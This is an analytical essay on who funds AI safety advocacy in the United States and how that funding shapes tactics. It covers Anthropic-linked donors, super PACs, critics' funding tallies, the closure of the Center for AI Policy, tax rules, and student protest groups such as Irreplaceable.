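Because of the transfer, Moskovitz and Tuna will not get richer if Anthropic does. They still have an interest in its success, because a larger return would let their philanthropy give away more. A group that persuaded Congress to slow Anthropic down would reduce the value of an asset meant for charity, and possibly for groups like itself.

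Coefficient Giving has since adopted a stricter rule for new investments. It sometimes funds for-profit AI safety and biosecurity companies, and it now plans to give any equity it receives from them directly to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) explains that this is meant to keep Coefficient Giving's AI policy work credibly independent. The rule removes the financial interest much more completely than the transfer did, but it doesn't cover the older Anthropic stake.

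The sums from Anthropic itself could be far larger. The company listed its shares on November 19, 2026, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Its valuation reached $1.5 trillion, and it plans to put 5 percent of its shares, worth about $75 billion at that price, into a public benefit fund. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* adds that the seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity, or $112 billion, and that the company matches employees' gifts of shares. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

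Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, put the intended giving from leading American AI firms at $37 billion or more a year. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, estimated roughly $40 billion, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that Berger's number was a modeled projection that depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public. Only a fraction of the money would reach AI safety, since donors also care about global health, animals and other causes. But even 5 percent of $40 billion would be $2 billion a year, about twice what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

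New donors could reduce the field's reliance on a single funder. Berger said he did not expect Coefficient Giving to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role". But the new donors would not be independent of each other, because most of their wealth is in the same few companies, which AI safety groups study, rate and try to regulate.

In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) asked what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80 percent of their value within two years. One person he consulted passed on an estimate of 10 percent for the odds of this, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspected that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes were heavily exposed to AI too. If a group had five funders who each held $1 billion in AI shares and gave away 5 percent of their holdings a year, a crash of that size would cut their combined annual giving from $250 million to $50 million.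 Having five funders instead of one would protect the group very little. Someone else replied to Chen that funding might matter much less after a crash, presumably because AI would then be advancing more slowly.

An employee who gives away Anthropic shares may sincerely want strong regulation of the company, and several have supported it. But a group whose donors all work at one company will hear that company's view of which rules are sensible more often than any other, and may be influenced by it. Anthropic's leaders and many AI safety groups already agreed on a good deal before the listing, so it will be difficult to tell this influence from ordinary agreement.

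### Public First Action

Anthropic's best-known gift to an advocacy group is the $20 million it gave to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, launched the effort in late 2025, and Anthropic announced its donation in February 2026. Judging by the dates, Anthropic backed an existing group rather than founding one, although the group's founders may well have known that AI company money was available.

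As a 501(c)(4), Public First Action does not have to name its donors. It sends money to three super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on election advertising but must disclose their donors. One is nonpartisan, one supports Democrats and one supports Republicans. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reports that Anthropic gave the group $20 million on the condition that it not be used to influence federal elections. The group had passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs, so that money must have come from other donors, whom it declined to name.

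An earmark limits what Anthropic's dollars pay for, but not necessarily their effect. If the group needs $6 million for salaries, polling and issue advertising, Anthropic's gift can cover all of it, which frees every other donor's money for elections.

Six publicly named people had given to the super PACs directly. They include Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, and Peter Lofgren, another Anthropic researcher. The largest individual donor was Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley, who gave $500,000. He told Transformer that he wanted to counteract the industry's political spending and was motivated particularly by the rival super PAC Leading the Future. That super PAC has money from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It discloses all its donors, but it also funds a nonprofit that does not.

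The criticism came from inside the network, since Transformer's publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, has received grants from Coefficient Giving. The article accused a safety group of failing to meet the standard of openness that the group demands of AI companies. This shows that shared funders and beliefs don't always prevent public criticism, though one article can't establish how free such grantees generally are to criticize.

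Such spending kept growing, and in October 2026 *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported a surge before the midterm elections.

### How much money critics count

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes critically about fear of AI, has spent years mapping the organizations and donors behind AI safety. Fortune (2025) reported her finding that hundreds of groups promoted strict regulation or a moratorium. She traced much of their money to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who had together contributed more than $1 billion. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, cited her work when he argued that somebody had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. In October 2026 she published a map with a total of nearly $3 billion.

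A total of that size is plausible for commitments, since Coefficient Giving's figures for 2024 to 2026 already come to about $1.5 billion, before counting other donors or earlier years. But it doesn't measure what AI safety groups have spent. American nonprofits usually file their tax returns months after the year ends, so the most recent money on a map from October 2026 has to come from announced grants, and much of it is for work in 2027 and 2028. Resolution may never receive its last $52 million, and some of the FTX Future Fund's promised grants were never paid because the exchange failed first.

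Adding up grants can also count the same money twice. Resolution plans to pass on a small part of its grant to other researchers. If it gave $5 million to a university group, a map that listed both grants would show $165 million, even though donors had given only $160 million. Much of the total also pays for technical research, which may affect policy only indirectly, whereas Sacks's argument is about public opinion.

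The Bull Moose Project, an advocacy group, claimed in a report that a network centered on Coefficient Giving had spent $5.9 billion and publicly pledged another $37.8 billion. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes the New York Post's article on the report and calls it deceptive. According to Pixel Envy, the Bull Moose Project reported that $611 million went to candidates, nonprofits that conceal their donors, and AI safety organizations. So by its own count, about a tenth of the spending went to the recipients it was complaining about. Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion to all its causes since 2014, and the largest share of Moskovitz and Tuna's giving has gone to global health.

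Weiss-Blatt's basic finding, that the money comes from a few donors who share one movement, survives these objections because Coefficient Giving's own figures support it. Sacks's conclusion also requires that people would not be worried about AI without the money. China offers a rough comparison, since it has billionaires but no equivalent of Coefficient Giving. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* describes ambitious people in Beijing who were concerned about AI safety without such a patron and would have loved to work on it full-time, but found almost no independent organizations that could pay them. The comparison is imperfect because Chinese law puts charities under the leadership of the Communist Party, which might prevent independent groups from forming even if a donor appeared.

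## Inside and outside tactics in patron-backed AI safety groups

Even if people would worry about AI without these donors, the donors may affect how that worry reaches companies and governments. For most of the field's history, they gave much more to inside tactics than to protest groups. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk from AI (the risk that it could wipe out or permanently disempower humanity) seriously. That money created a supply of people who went to work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government.

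### Three researchers for every advocate

The usual evidence for this tilt is a count of jobs. In 2025 the executive director of the Center for AI Policy, a small lobbying group in Washington, tried to list everyone working on AI governance in the United States, using organizations' websites and LinkedIn. He counted people with titles such as researcher, fellow or policy analyst as researchers, and people in government relations, communications or engagement as advocates. He divided managers and support staff by what their colleagues did. He found 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, about 3.6 to one. *The current bottleneck is political will*, a 2026 essay by the head of CeSIA, a French think tank, gives the same ratio, but it doesn't appear to come from a separate count.

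The director left out technical safety researchers, government employees, most professors, and people who recruit for the field or run its conferences. He also left out the ten people at his own center, who were about to lose their jobs, and the 22 at Epoch AI. Adding his staff as advocates lowers the ratio of researchers to advocates to 3.1, while adding Epoch's as researchers raises it to 4.0. Adding the 64 researchers he counted at three British institutes would raise it to 4.8. Researchers sometimes brief officials themselves, but even after he made a generous allowance for this, the ratio was nearly three.

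He didn't publish the list, partly because some organizations prefer a low profile, so outsiders cannot easily check his classifications. He would still count an analyst who spends two days a week in Senate offices as a researcher. But about 73 of the 202 researchers would have to be misclassified for the two groups to be equal, so his basic finding is probably right for 2025.

The ratio is a poor measure of outside tactics, however, because research and lobbying are both inside tactics. If half of the advocates were lobbyists, about 89 percent of the people counted did inside work. Even if every advocate had organized protests, the outside share would have been only 22 percent. But the count covers only paid jobs, so the ratio reflects what donors pay for better than what the whole movement does. Protest depends heavily on volunteers, and a group with two employees and 300 volunteers would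 add only two to the total.

A former research fellow at the center tried to estimate how much AI safety funding goes to direct advocacy, meaning the kind of lobbying a (c)(4) does. Less than 2 percent of publicly listed grants seemed to go to it. After allowing for unlisted grants, the fellow's best guess was 2.5 percent of roughly $800 million a year, or $20 million, with 90 percent confidence that the share was between 1 and 15 percent. The $800 million also includes technical research, and most of the people who do that research would probably not become lobbyists.

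Such counts can easily miss things. In 2026 another writer searched for the word "policy" among 158 grants Coefficient Giving had listed for 2025 and found three. A reader named five more, each over $1 million, including grants to the Center for a New American Security and GovAI. As far as the writer knew, all five recipients were also charities that could do little lobbying, so the missed grants supported policy research but did not ease the shortage of lobbyists.

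The center's director blamed the tilt on grantmakers. He looked up the staff who handled AI safety at five large funders and counted the equivalent of 19 people with research backgrounds and five with political experience, a ratio of 3.8 to one. He concluded that grantmakers tend to fund people like themselves. The two ratios are strikingly close, but partly because of how he weighted experience. He counted a few years of political work as half an expert and a few internships as 15 percent of one, and he did not count time at a Washington think tank as political experience.

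A common origin could also explain the match. Effective altruism attracted people who like long documents and careful arguments, and some of them became grantmakers while others joined think tanks. Both groups would then be full of researchers even if neither had influenced the other.

The training programs are better evidence that patrons contributed. In 2025 more than ten fellowships prepared people for AI safety research, and none prepared them for advocacy. A graduate worried about AI who had no view about tactics could find a stipend for research but not for lobbying. In the terms used earlier, this is closer to creation than to steering, since nobody had to give up protesting to get the stipend.

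### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy's staff wrote at length about its closure, giving a rare account of how funders choose groups from the perspective of one that was turned down.

The center opened in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics. By January 2025 it had ten staff, including people with at least a decade of experience on Capitol Hill, and needed about $1.6 million a year. It wanted Congress to require private audits of the most advanced AI systems and to let a small federal office block a system's release if the audit was unsatisfactory. By May 2025 its staff had held 406 meetings with congressional offices, and the center had $150,000 left, enough for about five weeks. It closed later that year.

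In 2024 several donors had given the center six-figure sums after a half-hour video call. In 2025 the director asked Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and five other possible funders, and none gave money. He said that none of them offered a specific criticism. Some had found more promising groups, some no longer thought politics was an effective way to make AI safer, and some had heard from third parties that the center was a poor investment. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had supported the center before, might have helped again, but probably not before September.

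The former fellow started with the director's explanation but partly abandoned it. Several people who knew the funders said the center's own mistakes had mattered more than any general reluctance to pay for advocacy. It had hired too quickly, put people in unsuitable jobs and lacked technical expertise. Two founding members left early after disagreements about direction. One outside observer guessed that the early money had come easily because donors trusted a well-connected original team member who later left. Another warned small donors that when every large funder has declined, the funders may know something they would rather not say publicly.

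Because the funders have stayed silent, it is impossible to choose confidently between these accounts. Their private information may have been damning, or it may have been gossip within a small circle. Open Philanthropy hired a governance expert in April 2025, shortly after its final decision to refuse the center. The hire fits the director's complaint that nobody there had been qualified to judge the application, though a more experienced grantmaker might also have refused it.

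The case is weaker evidence about protest than its prominence suggests, because the center relied almost entirely on inside tactics. Its staff met officials, drafted bills and held briefings. They did not campaign for a pause in AI development, because congressional aides responded to that idea with blank stares. The closest the center came to a mass campaign was a day in February 2025 when students from 14 universities showed congressional staff what AI systems could do.

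So any selection by the funders was among groups that used inside tactics. In August 2024 Open Philanthropy gave $3 million to Americans for Responsible Innovation, another Washington advocacy group. It worked on a wider range of AI issues than the center and, by the center's account, put more effort into moderate bills. The grant is some evidence that the funder preferred moderate demands. But the group also had a larger team with more political experience, so a funder that cared only about competence might have made the same choice.

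### Tax law, backlash and agreement

Tax law gives American donors a reason to prefer research to lobbying. Under the rules that began in 2026, a donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million in cash to a 501(c)(3) charity can't deduct the first $25,000, which is half a percent of her income. She saves 35 cents in federal tax on each dollar of the remaining $975,000, so the gift costs her $658,750. Gifts to a 501(c)(4) lobbying group aren't deductible, so for the same cost to her the group would get only $658,750, about a third less.

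Institutions face further obstacles. A private foundation can give to a (c)(4) only for nonpartisan purposes and has to supervise how the group spends the money. Many donor-advised funds and corporate matching programs can't give to (c)(4)s at all. Charities that pass on other people's money have limited lobbying budgets. Manifund, a charity that runs a project-funding website, could commit at least $50,000 of its budget for (c)(4)s to the Center for AI Policy, but its staff were unsure about the $400,000 the center hoped to raise there.

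These rules explain a shortage of lobbyists much better than a shortage of protesters. A (c)(3) can organize protests, as PauseAI US does against advanced AI, and its donors still get the full deduction. The law evidently isn't the only obstacle, since a donor who follows these groups closely reported in 2026 that nearly all the charities doing public advocacy on extreme risk were also short of money.

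Fear of backlash applies to both lobbying and protest. A failed research grant wastes some money, but a failed campaign can make the issue partisan, attach it to an unpopular bill or persuade key officials that the people worried about AI are cranks. Some grantmakers also worried that a clumsy group would use up the time that congressional staff had for the subject. The head of CeSIA replies that AI policy is already partisan and that current regulation is already flawed. That is true, but a failed campaign can still make the issue more partisan.

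The deeper disagreement is about how likely an AI takeover is. Dean Ball, a policy writer discussed in the essay, thinks hasty laws would be hard to undo and would do more harm than good. If the chance of a takeover is around one in two, as the essay supposes, the harm from a bad law is small by comparison. If it is one in a hundred, Ball's caution looks sensible. The essay also cites research in which ten-minute conversations on voters' doorsteps shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 of a standard deviation, and concludes that advocates must repeat themselves. A skeptical funder could conclude from the same number that advocacy is a poor use of money.

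A third possibility is that the groups themselves, not only their funders, thought outside tactics would fail. There is good evidence that many chose a quiet approach without being told to. The head of CeSIA writes that almost all the think tanks whose members talk freely about extinction in private are vague about it in public. About ten civil society organizations, most of them signatories of an earlier call for limits on AI, sent an international consultation a joint submission that named no specific risk, because the drafters thought officials might stop reading if they saw one. CeSIA refused to sign and sent its own version, but it had also removed the page about risks from its website, a decision its head now regards as a mistake.

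The pressure in that story came from the groups' expectations about officials, and no funder appears in it. In the earlier model of shared beliefs, these groups' own preferences would already have been close to the funder's, although their years in the same small professional circle may have helped to form those preferences.

Some critics suspect financial motives. The head of PauseAI US accused Open Philanthropy of giving her the runaround because it wanted Anthropic to win. Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic and Karnofsky's marriage make the suspicion understandable. But a stake in the company does not reliably stop a patron from funding its opponents. Jaan Tallinn also invested in Anthropic, and his Survival and Flourishing Fund supported both the Center for AI Policy and PauseAI, which wants a treaty that would ban the kind of AI Anthropic is trying to build.

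More ordinary explanations probably account for some of the gap. One grantmaker said that few people applied for money to work on policy and that many applicants would do better to join an existing organization. Someone at Open Philanthropy wrote that its strategy supported public communication and advocacy, but that hiring staff who understood the field had taken time.

### Patrons who pay for outside work

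Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, started PauseAI as an activist project in 2023, and volunteers were protesting within weeks. PauseAI's American organization has more than 15 local groups, whose members hold public meetings and contact their representatives. Its head said that its funders included the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and that its donors were more varied than those of most charities in effective altruism. These patrons funded an existing protest movement and did not turn it into a think tank, although the group now also lobbies and has held more than 100 meetings with policymakers.

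Even a patron-backed inside group can turn to outside tactics. In *The Flood*, Leicht describes how Americans for Responsible Innovation opposed a draft AI bill that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte presented in 2026. The draft would have written the strongest state rules on advanced AI into federal law and, in exchange, overridden many other state laws. The group ran advertisements against Trahan, one of which ended with images of a candlelight vigil for dead children.

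Leicht, who liked the draft, thinks the group was protecting an alliance with unions, child safety campaigners and populists that had defeated an earlier attempt to block state laws. On that account, its allies rather than its patrons pulled it toward confrontation. He worries that other politicians will now hesitate to propose a compromise on AI. His larger complaint is that only a few advocacy groups are ready to receive the money AI company employees are about to have, and that most of these groups follow the same strategy. If he is right, the new money could fund much more outside work, all of the same kind.

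These advertisements and the online videos that safety donors have begun to fund are outside tactics only in the broad sense, which doesn't require disruption. The Philadelphia Inquirer described the videos as a change of strategy. ControlAI, whose founder complained of a "massive awareness gap with the public", is one of the groups working with video creators. Nonprofits also supported "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 open letter. A letter applies public pressure, but its effect depends more on who signs it than on how many people would march for it.

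AI changed so much between 2023 and 2026 that funders and groups could have concluded separately that it was time to address the public. This shift is therefore not a clear case of the test proposed earlier, which looks at whether grantees follow when a funder changes its mind.

Humans First Action, a conservative group that calls for an America First approach to AI, recently held town hall meetings in ten cities in six states. A 2026 guide for AI safety donors recommended giving to it. It is unclear who paid to start the group, so it isn't proof that safety patrons are willing to found populist groups.

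Irreplaceable would be the strongest counterexample, if the reports about it are correct. According to Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign*, it launched on August 28, 2026, with veterans of the climate groups Sunrise Movement and 350.org. It wanted a pause in AI development and public control of the technology, and was recruiting students to lead walkouts at more than 100 colleges in October. It offered organizers $2,000 a week to look after about a dozen campuses each.

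Protos, a cryptocurrency news site, is plainly hostile. Much of its article ties the campaign to effective altruism through the crimes of Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues, which have no bearing on who founded Irreplaceable. More usefully, it reports that Jeremy Ornstein, an Irreplaceable strategist, also works for the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. It also reports that the founder of an AI safety fellowship, announcing a new class on August 27, described Irreplaceable as having originated at the center.

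The person who gave that description had no obvious reason to invent it, but Protos does not report that either organization has confirmed it. If it is accurate, an established safety nonprofit created a protest group, much as unions once created a lobby of retired people, and having a patron as founder led to more disruption instead of less. Even then, the center's own funders may not have chosen this. They may have given the center general support and learned about the walkouts afterwards.

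### Astroturf

In 2025 David Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a network he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Astroturf usually means something narrower, a campaign that looks like spontaneous citizen action but has a hidden sponsor. Outside money alone doesn't prove astroturfing, or nearly every citizen group in Walker's survey would qualify. It matters more whether the sponsor is hidden, whether real supporters take part, and whether people held the opinion before the campaign began.

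The first point of the charge is wrong about the field as a whole, since Coefficient Giving publishes many of its grants and advertises for people to start new organizations. Some funding is harder to see, however, and Longview Philanthropy seems not to list most of its grants. The director of the Center for AI Policy also wrote that some organizations concerned mainly with catastrophe take care to look like ordinary think tanks. These organizations disclose their funders but are less open about why they are funded.

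Irreplaceable does worse at disclosing its funders. Protos found that its public pages named an education fund and an action fund but no donors, so a student who joined a walkout could not have learned from those pages who was paying the organizers. Somebody had announced the group's link to the Center for AI Safety to the effective altruism community, but few undergraduates would have seen the announcement.

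Irreplaceable's real support is harder to judge. Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026) reported that students at Northeastern and other colleges walked out as part of a nationwide protest, and that the organizers wanted a freeze on AI development. Members of a teachers' union joined them at the State House, where the union's president talked about screens in schools. The report doesn't mention Irreplaceable, though the tactic and the central demand match its plans. Unions and parties often pay organizers, and this doesn't make the marchers fake. But an organizer paid $2,000 a week can produce a crowd for one afternoon, so students who kept meeting after the pay stopped would be a better sign of support.

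Students were hostile to AI well before August 2026. Global News' *Stanford graduates stage walkout during Google CEO's commencement address* cites a 2025 Harvard poll in which about 70 percent of college students saw AI as a threat to their job prospects. In May 2026, graduates at several universities booed speakers who praised the technology. The Stanford walkout is weaker evidence of hostility to AI, because a pro-Palestinian group organized it over Google's work with Israel and immigration authorities. The Telegraph India's *Why GenZ is hating on AI* (2026) reports a Gallup finding that seven in ten Americans opposed data centers in their area. On August 10, more than two weeks before Irreplaceable's launch, over 30 students protested with the Sunrise Movement at OpenAI's lobbying office in Washington, and police arrested several of them, according to Common Dreams (2026).

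Some protests also begin with no visible patron. In November 2026 nearly 200 students walked out of an arts high school in New Haven after it used AI to make a poster of one of them, Gabriel. WSHU's *New Haven students walk out over AI* (2026) describes how he and a friend, Ash Emka, planned a petition and then the walkout. They may have heard about the college protests, but they had their own grievance in the poster. Cases like this are hard to reconcile with Sacks's claim that donors produced the distrust.

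His argument is stronger on the point that the donors and the crowds worry about different things. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI. Students in New Haven and Boston talked about art, jobs, privacy and drinking water. If a patron mainly fears extinction and recruits students by talking about jobs, the supporters and their opinions are genuine, but they may not have chosen the policy the patron wants.

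Some in the movement hope to close the gap openly. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes a march past AI companies' London offices by people who cared about safety, labor, art and democracy, and who then discussed their differences in small groups. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the field may need a broader base to get what it wants. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* is more doubtful because the Hollywood writers, the neighbors of a data center and the people who study superintelligence have no common goal, though a single demand to slow down could unite them for a while.

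The industry's groups should face the same three tests. Leading the Future, the industry's super PAC, is open about its donors. It spends their money on elections and doesn't need crowds, so it is a wealthy lobby rather than astroturf. Common Dreams published a projection that the super PAC would spend $200 million on the midterms, ten times Anthropic's gift to Public First Action. Build American AI, the nonprofit connected to Leading the Future, advertises to the public without naming its donors, the same fault as Irreplaceable's. But its connection to the super PAC is public, so a viewer who looked it up could guess which industry was paying.

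The industry side does worse on real supporters. Most of its effort goes into advertising and campaign spending, whereas PauseAI has local groups that meet. Public opinion before these groups began is harder to compare. Opposition to local data centers suggests that popular opinion is against the industry, but someone can dislike a data center and still want one national AI law instead of fifty state ones, which is a large part of what the industry wants.

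### Two funding shocks

AI safety has lost a major source of money twice. The first time was in November 2022, when the FTX Future Fund's staff resigned and all its grantees lost their patron within days, for reasons unrelated to their work. The fund had committed about $160 million by that September.

Open Philanthropy invited groups that had lost FTX money to apply for funding. The Center for AI Safety, which had received $6.5 million from FTX's Future Fund, got about $5 million in general support from Open Philanthropy at around the same time. Lawyers for the bankrupt exchange investigated the FTX payments to the center. Protos reported that Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to return its FTX donations.

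The surviving groups therefore depended on patrons as much as before, but had fewer of them. It is hard to tell from the episode whether FTX had influenced their tactics, because Open Philanthropy held much the same views as the Future Fund. Nobody seems to have counted the projects that closed or never opened, so the evidence has the same survivorship bias as Walker's survey.

In 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, withdrew from several areas that Open Philanthropy had supported, including the possible moral status of AI systems and parts of the rationalist community, the online movement for clearer thinking that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing. The foundation was still rich but had changed its mind about what it wanted to be associated with. Funding also ended for many Republican-leaning think tanks, such as the Foundation for American Innovation. In *lukeprog's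 quick takes*, Muehlhauser tried to clarify Open Philanthropy's position on such policy work. A reader took his not mentioning Good Ventures as a sign that the foundation was closed to right-of-center grants.

There is no obvious sign that any of the conservative groups moved toward the center to regain their funding, as some might have if grantees adjust their views to please a patron. The Foundation for American Innovation, which was about ten years old and had other donors, remained conservative. A group founded with Good Ventures' money would have been a better test of dependence.

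Lightcone Infrastructure runs LessWrong, the website where many AI safety researchers publish, and a conference center in Berkeley. Open Philanthropy had been one of its main funders. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker publicly praised its work, which gave other donors reason to think the decision to stop funding it did not reflect a hidden failing. Lightcone asked its readers for $3 million to get through 2025. In 2026 it was still open but still short of money.

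The Center for AI Policy made a similar appeal a few months later but still closed. Nobody at the funders that had refused it vouched for it in public, which probably hurt. It also had fewer people to ask. Lightcone's readers use its website every day and would notice if it disappeared, which gives them the kind of selective incentive to donate that Olson described. The center did its work in meetings with congressional staff, who could not fund it. One donor sent $10,000, but the center would have needed 160 gifts of that size every year.
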